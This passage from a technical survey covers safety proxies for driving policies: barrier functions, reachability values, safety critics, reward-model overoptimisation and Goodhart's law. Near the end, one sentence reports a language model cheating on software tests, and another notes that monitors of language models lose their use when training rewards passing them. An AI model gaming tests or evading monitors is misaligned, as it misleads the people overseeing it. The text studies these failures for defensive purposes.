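The time-gap version works better because braking affects h directly. The rate at which the gap changes depends only on the two speeds, and brakes need time to change a speed. When the follower brakes at a rate b, the new h changes at 1.8b − w, so the condition becomes

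b ≥ (w − αh) / 1.8

Suppose the follower drives at 22 m/s, the leader at 10 m/s, and α is 0.5 per second. At a gap of 50 m, h is 10.4 m and the follower must brake at 3.8 m/s² or more. If it reaches the boundary, a gap of 39.6 m, at the same speed, it must brake at 6.7 m/s² or more.

The controller of Ames and colleagues chooses the force at the wheels by solving a small optimisation problem at each moment. The force must satisfy the barrier condition. Reaching the driver's set speed is a soft goal, which the controller can miss in exchange for a penalty in the optimisation. In their simulation, the car reached the set speed of 22 m/s when it could do so while keeping the time gap, and otherwise slowed to the leader's speed.

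The first version exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration because nothing restricted the force it could use. Ames and colleagues therefore defined a smaller safe region, containing only states from which the permitted braking is enough to maintain the time gap. For a leader at constant speed, a short calculation gives the extra distance required whenever w is greater than 1.8b:

extra distance = (w − 1.8b)² / (2b)

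If the follower in the example may brake at no more than 3 m/s², it needs another 7.3 m and has to start braking at a gap of 46.9 m. It then reaches the 1.8 s limit just as its braking becomes sufficient to stay there. Without this correction, the barrier condition could require more braking than the car can or may apply. The limit on TTC failed in the same way.

### Safety under the best remaining response

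Ames and colleagues had to work out the smaller safe region by hand. Reachability analysis calculates it from a model of how the car and its surroundings move. The designer first defines a margin m(s) for each state s, such as the gap in metres, which is negative after a failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur if the car responds as well as possible from then on. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, express this as the safety Bellman equation:

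V(s) = min { m(s), maximum over actions of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows the action. A state is safe if V is zero or positive. If other drivers may act badly, the designer adds a minimum over their actions, so that the car's best response has to work against the worst they can do.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the best response is full braking, so the value is the gap minus the stopping distance. A car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that deliver 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so at 30 m from the obstacle the value is 5 m. If two cars are both travelling at 30 m/s, and the leader may brake at 8 m/s² while the follower can brake at 6 m/s² without delay, the value is the gap minus 18.75 m. A gap of 5 m then has a value of −13.75 m, although TTC is infinite because the cars' speeds are equal.

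Reinforcement learning needs a version with a discount factor γ below 1, because repeated updates then converge to a single solution. The discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) m(s) + γ min { m(s), maximum over actions of V(s′) }

This differs from the usual return, which adds up rewards, so that a long stretch of good driving can offset a near miss. With γ close to 1, V is determined almost entirely by the worst moment. A lower γ gives more weight to the present, so V can be positive, indicating safety, even when a crash is coming. Suppose the car cannot avoid a crash, and the gap at successive steps is 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 m, then stays at −2 m. The value at the start is +1.6 m with γ at 0.9 and −1.6 m with γ at 0.99.

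The value accounts for the policy's influence because it is calculated over every action available to the car. TTC assumes that the car will do nothing, so a policy can exploit the difference between that assumption and its actual behavior. The undiscounted value leaves no such difference to exploit. If a state has a negative value and no collision has happened yet, every action leads to another state with a negative value, so the policy cannot make the value positive by braking briefly or matching the leader's speed. If the value is positive, some sequence of actions avoids a collision, provided the model is right.

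A policy can still raise the value by dropping back or slowing down, but these actions make the car safer. The other ways of changing a reading are still possible. The value is wrong wherever the model is wrong, and the designer may have left something important out of the margin. Calculating the value exactly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so Oh and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it.

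### Reward term, constraint or filter

A designer can use any of these measures in training, or to check a policy's actions while it drives. A reward term subtracts points for danger, which the policy can earn back through progress. A long-run constraint sets a limit on the average cost, for instance on the expected number of dangerous steps per journey, and training maximises the other rewards within it:

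maximise return − λ (expected cost − limit)

The training algorithm raises the multiplier λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, so the designer does not have to guess a penalty weight. But the limit applies only to the average cost, so a policy that stays within it can still take a serious risk on a particular journey.

A safety filter checks each action before the car executes it and replaces the dangerous ones. The policy cannot trade safety for progress, because the replacement happens regardless of reward. The simplest reachability-based version does not intervene until V reaches zero, then takes over completely with the best safe response. Oh et al. point out that such late interventions can be abrupt.

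Their own filter searches for the action closest to the driver's that meets a barrier condition, which lets the margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction at each step. In a racing simulator study with 83 people, it improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance. Drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with it than with a conventional filter, and safety was at least as good.

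#### A reward term based on RSS

Tests of policies trained with RSS as a reward term show both its benefit and its limits. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) trained driving policies in the CARLA simulator at junctions without traffic lights. All policies received penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. One version added a risk term that combined fixed clearances with RSS distances and used a logarithmic TTC penalty for crossing traffic. The table compares results at unfamiliar junctions for this reward and the same reward without the risk term.

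| Traffic | Result | Without risk term | With risk term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Collisions | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Light | Left the road | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Light | Reached the goal | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Light | Average speed | 3.26 m/s | 3.47 m/s |
| Dense | Collisions | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Dense | Left the road | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Dense | Reached the goal | 36.3% | 48.4% |
| Dense | Average speed | 2.91 m/s | 2.78 m/s |

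This is better evidence than an improvement in TTC would be, because collisions are part of the target. Speed hardly changed, so the policies did not become safer by standing still. However, an increase in cars leaving the road offset close to half of the reduction in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this as a necessary trade-off between keeping safe distances and completing the task. Leaving the road can also reduce the risk penalty by increasing the distance to other vehicles, though the results do not show how often that was the reason. Even with the risk term, almost one in five journeys in light traffic ended in a collision.

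#### Constraints and filters compared

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the three approaches in CARLA. The baselines included a policy rewarded for speed and penalised for collisions, a policy with a long-run constraint, and a filter that tries the policy's actions in order of preference until one passes a safe-distance test. Like RSS, the test checks whether the car behind could stop if the car in front braked as hard as possible.

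Another baseline added several changes to the filter, including a rule that treats a vehicle near a lane line as being in both lanes. Yan and colleagues' proposed method also uses this rule. The method rewards speed only while distances are safe, and it trains separate networks for situations in which the filter has ruled out some actions.

| Method | Collision-free, two lanes | Collision-free, forced lane changes | Collision-free, motorway exit | Took the exit |
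|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 8.6% | 5.0% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Long-run constraint | 96.9% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Filter | 100% | 38.0% | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| Filter with lane-line rule | 100% | 87.5% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 80.2% |

In ordinary two-lane traffic, the constraint and the filters prevented nearly all collisions. When neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into the lane, both the constraint and the basic filter failed in more than 60 per cent of runs. The filter did much better with the lane-line rule and its accompanying changes, so its protection depended heavily on how it represented the other cars.

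The filter prevented nearly all collisions, but the policy still had to take the exit, and the car missed it in more than half of the runs. Yan and colleagues' method had equally few collisions and took the exit far more often, so the filter alone did not cause the missed exits. In three-lane traffic, the car using their method averaged 7.3 m/s and had no collisions. When other cars forced their way in, it averaged 6.7 m/s and collided in 13.4 per cent of runs.

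These tests were easier than real motorway driving in some respects. The policy's car could not exceed 10 m/s, and it received the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles from the simulator. The methods also differed in ways unrelated to safety handling, so the table does not isolate the effect of a constraint or a filter.

### Worst cases, caution and model error

No car can rule out every accident, so RSS needs a limit on how much bad behaviour it allows for. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if all the vehicles around it steer towards it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumptions, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. If the car ahead stops abruptly because it has hit something, the 60 m gap is too short and the proof doesn't apply.

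Allowing for the instant stop would raise the gap to 116 m, but even a 60 m gap reduces how many vehicles a lane can carry. With cars 5 m long at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,660 vehicles an hour at 60 m, compared with about 2,500 at 38 m, the gap that received the highest car-following reward. Other drivers may also move into the longer gap, and the car then has to drop back again. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) proposes a barrier that adapts to reduce such excess caution, and demonstrates it on adaptive cruise control.

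RSS is also designed to keep a car from causing accidents, which is a narrower aim than making accidents rare and mild. In the basic single-lane case, the follower is responsible for a rear-end collision. If a faulty sensor reading makes an automated car brake hard, the car behind may hit it, even though the cruise controller keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Another RSS rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, so RSS does not let a car ignore the traffic behind it. But a measure that covers only the vehicle ahead doesn't include the danger of being hit from behind.

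Model error is harder to bound. On the wet road in the RSS example, a controller that still assumes dry conditions leaves a gap that is 29 m too short. Testing in simulation doesn't solve this problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can accurately predict one policy's accident rate and still be wrong about another's. The new policy might confuse human drivers by doing something unusual, and the simulator may not model their reaction.

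### Policies that drive at the boundary

A filter can make model errors more dangerous. If training rewards speed and the filter intervenes only at the boundary, the policy gains nothing by staying further away, so it may spend much of its time where a small model error leads to a crash. A policy that always leaves 60.1 m when 60 m would do has no room for a wet patch or a late sensor reading, unlike a human driver who leaves 80 m.

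A barrier condition makes the car approach the boundary more smoothly, but the car can still end up at the boundary. In the cruise-control example, a driver who sets a speed above the lead car's will normally follow at about 1.8 s, the shortest time gap the controller allows.

The policy may also come to rely on the filter. If training scores only the corrected actions, a policy can output full acceleration behind a slower car and leave the braking to the filter. Its good results would then depend on the filter, much as some planners' NAVSIM scores depended on the tracking controller. Designers can discourage this by penalising each intervention, or by using what Oh and colleagues call filter-aware planning, in which the policy predicts the filter's interventions and avoids situations that would trigger them.

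Developers can check for both problems by recording how often the filter intervenes and how much distance the car keeps beyond the minimum. They can also repeat the test with brakes 10 or 20 per cent weaker than the filter assumes. The weaker brakes should cause many additional collisions if the policy drives at the minimum distance, but few if it normally keeps more.

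## Safety estimates made by a neural network

The measures used in adaptive cruise control come from formulas, so an engineer can work out in advance where they fail. No formula predicts how every pedestrian and cyclist in a town will move, so researchers can instead train a neural network to estimate the danger and use its output as the safety proxy. The network can cover dangers that TTC leaves out, such as following closely at equal speed, if its training data include the outcomes of those situations. But its errors are harder to predict than a formula's, and a policy trained to lower the estimate tends to exploit them.

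A neural network may estimate TTC itself. For example, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels films the van described earlier, 40 m away with a TTC of 4 s. The van's image is 50 pixels wide and grows by 1.25 pixels in a tenth of a second. A half-pixel error in measuring that growth changes the estimated TTC to 2.9 s or 6.7 s, depending on the direction of the error. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but delays the estimate.

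Other networks estimate future danger directly. A safety critic estimates the probability of failure if the policy takes a particular action now. A learned barrier function approximates the safety value from reachability analysis. Oh and colleagues trained one for their racing filter through interaction with the simulator, without equations for the car's motion. Their network gives a value for each combination of situation and action, so the filter can compare actions without a separate model to predict their outcomes.

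### How a safety critic learns

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained simulated robots that received only one piece of safety information: a signal c that is 1 when the robot fails and 0 otherwise. From this signal the critic learns Q(s, a), the estimated risk of taking action a in situation s. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

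c + γ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there and γ is the discount factor. The step that causes a failure gets a target of 1, the step before it a target of γ, and so on, so the warning spreads back to the decisions that led to the failure.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues make the critic deliberately cautious by adding a second term to its training objective:

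α × (average Q of recorded actions − average Q of actions the policy would choose)

Training minimises this term together with the prediction error. This raises the estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions already in the data. The weight α sets the strength of both effects.

When the robot acts, the policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate is above a threshold, the policy proposes another. In practice, the algorithm draws up to 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimate, even if none of them meets the threshold, which is

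(1 − γ) × (permitted failure rate − recent failure rate)

With γ at 0.99, a permitted rate of 3 per cent and a recent rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above 3 per cent, the threshold is negative and no sensible estimate can meet it. The choice then depends only on which of the 100 estimates is lowest.

The tests covered five simulated tasks, including pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it and walking on four legs without falling. The method reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. This is good evidence because the researchers counted actual failures rather than relying on the critic's estimates. Some other methods also reached almost no failures, but later in training. Even when the permitted failure rate was zero, the robots failed quite often at first,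 which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training.

They also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure after each update of the policy:

permitted rate + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk, δ limits how far one update may change the policy, and ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any situation. With γ at 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, the last term is 14. Since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee then rules nothing out unless the critic overestimates risk considerably.

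### Why the lowest estimate is too low

A policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose risk the critic has underestimated. Suppose a policy considers 100 actions that each carry a true risk of 5 per cent. The critic's estimates are correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points, below zero, so the chosen action has an estimated risk of about 0 per cent but a true risk of 5 per cent.

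A threshold does not prevent this. Each of these actions has a 16 per cent chance of being estimated at below 3 per cent, so a policy that keeps drawing actions until one passes needs about six attempts on average.

In this example, the only harm in choosing by the critic is that the risk looks smaller than it is. If the true risks also vary, choosing by the critic lowers the risk, but by less than the estimates suggest. When the true risks and the critic's errors each have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the chosen action has an estimated risk of about 1.5 per cent and a true risk of about 3.2 per cent. Half of the apparent reduction is real, because half of the variation in the estimates comes from true differences in risk.

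Training can also introduce this error into the critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out that many algorithms minimise the estimated cost whenever the policy breaks its safety limit. The minimum of several noisy estimates is on average below the true minimum, and the algorithm uses it as the training target for the previous step's estimate. If every step adds an underestimate of 0.05 percentage points, the total approaches 5 points when the discount factor γ is 0.99, enough for the critic to estimate a 5 per cent risk as zero.

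Gao, Ding and colleagues compared the critics' cost estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Two established methods consistently and significantly underestimated the cost across several environments. A learned barrier can also overestimate safety, because its training takes the maximum of estimated safety values over the available actions, which tends to select values that are too high.

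### Situations missing from the training data

The selection effect occurs even when the training data cover every situation the policy reaches. A second problem arises when the policy moves to situations the data do not cover. The network's errors there may all be in the same direction, and more data of the same kind will not correct them. Suppose a critic is trained on human driving in which nobody follows 5 m behind another car at 30 m/s. If crashes in the data mostly involved high closing speeds, the critic may estimate a low risk for following that closely at equal speed, even if it is accurate elsewhere.

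*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example from a filter that works with camera images and uses a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. A simulated car has to avoid two regions, but the training data contain no examples of it entering one of them. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would rate the drive as safe.

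A check for unfamiliar situations also misses this jump if it examines only the predicted ending, because that ending looks like ordinary driving. Seo and colleagues therefore measure how uncertain the transition is, given the situation and the action that led to it.

### What reward models show about overoptimisation

The best measurements of what happens as optimisation continues come from language models. Developers often train them with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which one they will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise such a score before the answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead.

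The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the pairs. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score. They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured the distance from the original policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

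best-of-n: d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, the first peaking at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 answers, and returns to its starting value at about 24 million answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

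One of their test questions was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a rambling description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions do not follow the curve neatly, and the top answer among 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55.

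The curves help separate the two problems. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score under selection, but would never fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore expect the fall to come mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

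### Later tests of the curves

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Later work supports the rise and fall but leaves the exact formula less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but a curve quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted them about equally well.

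Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons improved the gold score, but they could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, a larger permitted divergence brings no further gain, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to choose better answers. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent.

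Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over this range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold scores. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, so they have not yet shown that the rule holds when a policy is trained.

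The theory limits the possible gain but does not explain why the score falls after its peak. The constants in these formulas also do not carry over to driving. To obtain them for a safety critic, researchers would have to optimise a policy against the critic to different degrees and count collisions in a simulator at each stage.

### Pessimistic ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. In a pessimistic ensemble, the policy has to use the highest of their risk estimates. Suppose four critics with independent errors rate the 100 actions from the earlier example. The lowest combined estimate is then about 3.8 per cent instead of 0, while the true risk is 5 per cent. But if all four critics make the same errors, the lowest estimate is 0 again. Critics trained on the same data are likely to share some errors, especially about situations missing from the data.

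*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four critics in this way and describes the method as a heuristic that makes underestimation less likely. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others, which concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

A safety estimate can also be too cautious. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains policies from a fixed dataset and judges safety by an upper estimate from several critics, which rules out some acceptable policies. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a training term to prevent the critic from overestimating risk. A critic that overestimates risk everywhere could leave a car with no acceptable action except standing still.

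Gao, Ding and colleagues raise the estimates only near known dangers. Their method stores unsafe situations that the policy recently encountered, adds a cost to situations that resemble them, and corrects the estimates if they become too high. It significantly reduced violations of the safety limits while keeping performance comparable. However, a danger unlike anything in the memory receives almost no extra cost.

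Seo and colleagues use an ensemble to detect unfamiliar situations. If its members' predictions differ too much, the filter treats the transition as a failure and steers away from it. They set the limit using recordings held out of training, so that a chosen share of familiar transitions, say 95 per cent, falls below it. This controls how often the filter rejects familiar transitions, but it can still miss unfamiliar ones because the members can agree on a wrong prediction. The calculation also assumes that the recordings come from the same kind of driving as the training data.

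### Retraining on the policy's own experience

If a policy moves to situations missing from the data, developers can collect data there and retrain the estimator. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do this throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated the possible benefit for reward models. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained proxy for each, the final gold score rises by

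β d log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant between rounds and that the distances can be summed, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Retraining also doesn't remove the loss from selecting on noise, because the new proxy has its own errors.

A safety critic needs failures to learn from, and these become rarer as the policy improves. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a manoeuvre fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A simulator can provide these attempts, but the results are only as accurate as its model of other drivers. On a real road, the policy would have to act on a mistaken estimate from the critic before the data could correct it.

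### Staying close to a reference policy

A penalty for departing from a reference policy keeps the new policy where the estimator has been reliable. For the KL penalty on actions that is standard in language-model training, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no benefit beyond that of stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues, who had proposed penalising differences in the situations that a policy reaches, derived a guarantee for that approach. If r is the correlation between proxy and target under the reference policy, then

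gain on target ≥ (1/r) × (gain on proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²))

The proxy and target gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much more often the new policy reaches certain combinations of situation and action than the reference policy does, and it grows quickly when those combinations were rare under the reference policy. If the correlation r between proxy and target is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the target improves by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.25, so the target might have become worse.

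The table gives scores on the target in three simulated tasks, where higher is better. The action penalty uses the KL divergence, and the situation penalty uses χ² for situations and actions together.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Blood glucose (thousands) | Pandemic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
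| Proxy with action penalty | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy with situation penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Target itself | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The situation penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks, but in pandemic control it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, presumably because much better policies behave very differently from the reference. The results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer could not identify without measuring the target.

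For collisions, the guarantee is weak. The reference policy rarely crashes, so the moment-to-moment correlation r between a safety estimate and crashes may be low. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², and if r is 0.1, the new policy would have to achieve more than 99.5 per cent of that maximum before the formula guaranteed any improvement. If the new policy reaches a situation that the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing. A reference policy that tailgates would also keep the new policy close to tailgating.

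### A measure kept out of training

A developer can also reserve a second measure for testing. If the critic's estimate improves while the second measure gets worse, the policy is probably exploiting the critic. For a driving policy, the obvious second measure is the number and severity of collisions in separate tests. A second critic trained on the same data would be a poor choice because it could share the first one's errors.

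The second measure loses its independence if the developer uses it to choose between policies. Suppose 20 versions of a policy all have a true crash rate of 5 per cent, and each completes 1,000 test drives. By chance, the best version will show a crash rate of about 3.7 per cent. Testing the chosen version on new drives would correct this, unless the developer repeats the process until a version passes.

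Training directly on the second measure can make it useless. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the target in their language-model experiment, but did not train a policy on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too. Monitors that check language models for bad behaviour can also become useless when training rewards a model for passing their checks.

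## When optimising a proxy stops serving its target

A safety critic that underestimates risk and a car that stops on a ramp to raise average speed both score well but produce bad results, and the causes and remedies differ. More data would correct some of the critic's errors, but the car would have kept stopping on the ramp however much data it was trained on, as long as its reward stayed the same.

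### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the relationship between a goal and a measure. In its basic model, someone keeps only the outcomes whose measure exceeds a threshold, hoping that the goal's value is also high in those outcomes.

In the **regressional** variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting a high measure also selects high noise, and the goal turns out lower than the measure suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure, although the goal still improves. The policy that picks the lowest of 100 noisy risk estimates is an example. When half of the variation in the estimates was noise, the chosen action had an estimated risk of 1.5 per cent and a true risk of 3.2 per cent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview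 of open problems in the theory of agents, describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here the correction moves each estimate halfway back to the average of 5 per cent, which turns 1.5 per cent into about 3.2 per cent.

In the **extremal** variant, selection can lead into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Sometimes the measure was a simplification that worked only in the observed range. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when an instrument reads too low in winds above its design limit. A reward with only a collision penalty is an example of this variant. Among cars in traffic, fewer collisions usually mean better driving, but cars that never move have the lowest collision rate. This variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

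In the causal case, an intervention can change the measure without the usual change in the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills that can alter the wind enough to invalidate the model a planner used to place them. The merging car that turns until its radar loses the vehicle behind is a simple driving example, because the turn changes the reading but not the danger.

In the **adversarial** variant, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. The closest case so far is GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on software tests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect this variant in their reward-model experiments because their models were too weak for such strategies. They warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

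Following 5 m behind another car at equal speed fits two variants of Goodhart's law. It is extremal because people rarely drive that way at 30 m/s, so human traffic provides little evidence about it. It is also causal because the link between long TTC and safety comes from careful drivers, who tend both to avoid closing fast and to leave a large gap. A policy that only matches the speed of the car ahead gets the long TTC without leaving that gap.

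The assertive merge is harder to classify. It is causal if the policy is just the designer's tool, but adversarial if the policy counts as an agent that, like the cobra breeders, responds to an incentive.

The policy that waited at green lights was stuck in a local optimum, and good driving still earned the highest score. Its behaviour fits none of the four types of Goodhart failure, because those result from too much optimisation and this policy had received too little.

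*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, therefore treats the variants as candidate explanations that need evidence of the mechanism. For tailgating, an engineer could study people who follow at 5 m. If they crash often despite long TTCs, the measure is wrong at that distance, whoever is driving. If they rarely crash but the policy often does, the policy has changed something else that their safety depended on.

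### Rare large errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error, that is, on how likely very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign case and allowed the error to depend on the goal. Suppose the goal and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero, with variances V and W and covariance C, and V is larger than W. Among outcomes whose measure exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is then about

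m × (V + C) / (V + W + 2C)

If V is 3, W is 1 and C is 0, the goal rises by 0.75 points for each point added to the threshold, but the correlation between measure and goal among the selected outcomes approaches zero as the threshold rises. So a designer can't conclude from the falling correlation that optimisation has stopped helping.

The result reverses in an example where very large errors are more common and tend to occur when the goal is low. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal falls towards its minimum. For one shape of the error distribution, doubling the threshold cuts that average to a quarter. When large errors are common but independent of the goal, further selection is useless but not harmful.

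Raw TTC can overstate safety without limit, since it is infinite for two cars travelling 5 m apart at the same speed. A reward that treats all TTC values above 7 s the same limits how much a policy can gain from a misleading value, but does not correct that value.

### Rewards that never conflict

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is simpler than the target but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost always impossible. They call two rewards hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

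J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, a change of policy can improve one return while lowering the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their theorem covers stochastic policies, which may choose between actions at random. If two rewards are unhackable over the set of all such policies, either they rank every policy in the same order or at least one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

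To see why, imagine a car that makes two decisions per journey. It brakes early or late for a slower vehicle, and before merging it waits for a long gap or takes a short one. Let p be the probability that it brakes early and w the probability that it waits. Suppose the target is 3p + w, while the proxy counts only early braking and is p.

| Policy | p | w | Target | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late, takes the short gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
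| Brakes late, waits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brakes early, takes the short gap | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Brakes early, waits | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Brakes early half the time, always waits | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Brakes early 60% of the time, never waits | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Among the four policies that never choose at random, some have equal proxy scores, but a worse policy never scores higher than a better one. In the last two rows, the policy that never waits has a higher proxy score than the other policy but a lower target value.

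The conflict arises because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. On a plot of p against w, policies with equal target returns lie on parallel lines, and so do policies with equal proxy returns. Where the two sets of lines cross, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the target. Such a step exists unless both returns increase in exactly the same direction or one of them never changes. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

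The step can be arbitrarily small, so the conflict also appears in any small region where the probabilities can vary freely. It remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

Restricting the choice to a finite set of policies helps, because Skalse and colleagues proved that there is then a proxy that never conflicts with the target, yet is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. For example, if braking were the car's only decision, any reward that was not constant would rank the policies with p at 0, 0.5 and 1 in that order or in reverse, so a non-constant proxy would either match the target's ranking or reverse it.

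Even when a safe proxy exists, the designer may not have found it. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that receives one point for each room it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, this reward never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom still earns two points and cleaning only the kitchen earns one, so the reward ranks work worth 2.5 above work worth 3.

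The theorem concerns possible conflicts, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition counts pairs of policies that training would never reach, and it counts tiny losses as well as disasters. The proof also covers only finite numbers of situations and actions, whereas speeds and distances are continuous. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that good performance on a learned reward is not enough, and they recommend validating the trained policy before deployment.

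### Training in a simulator that is wrong

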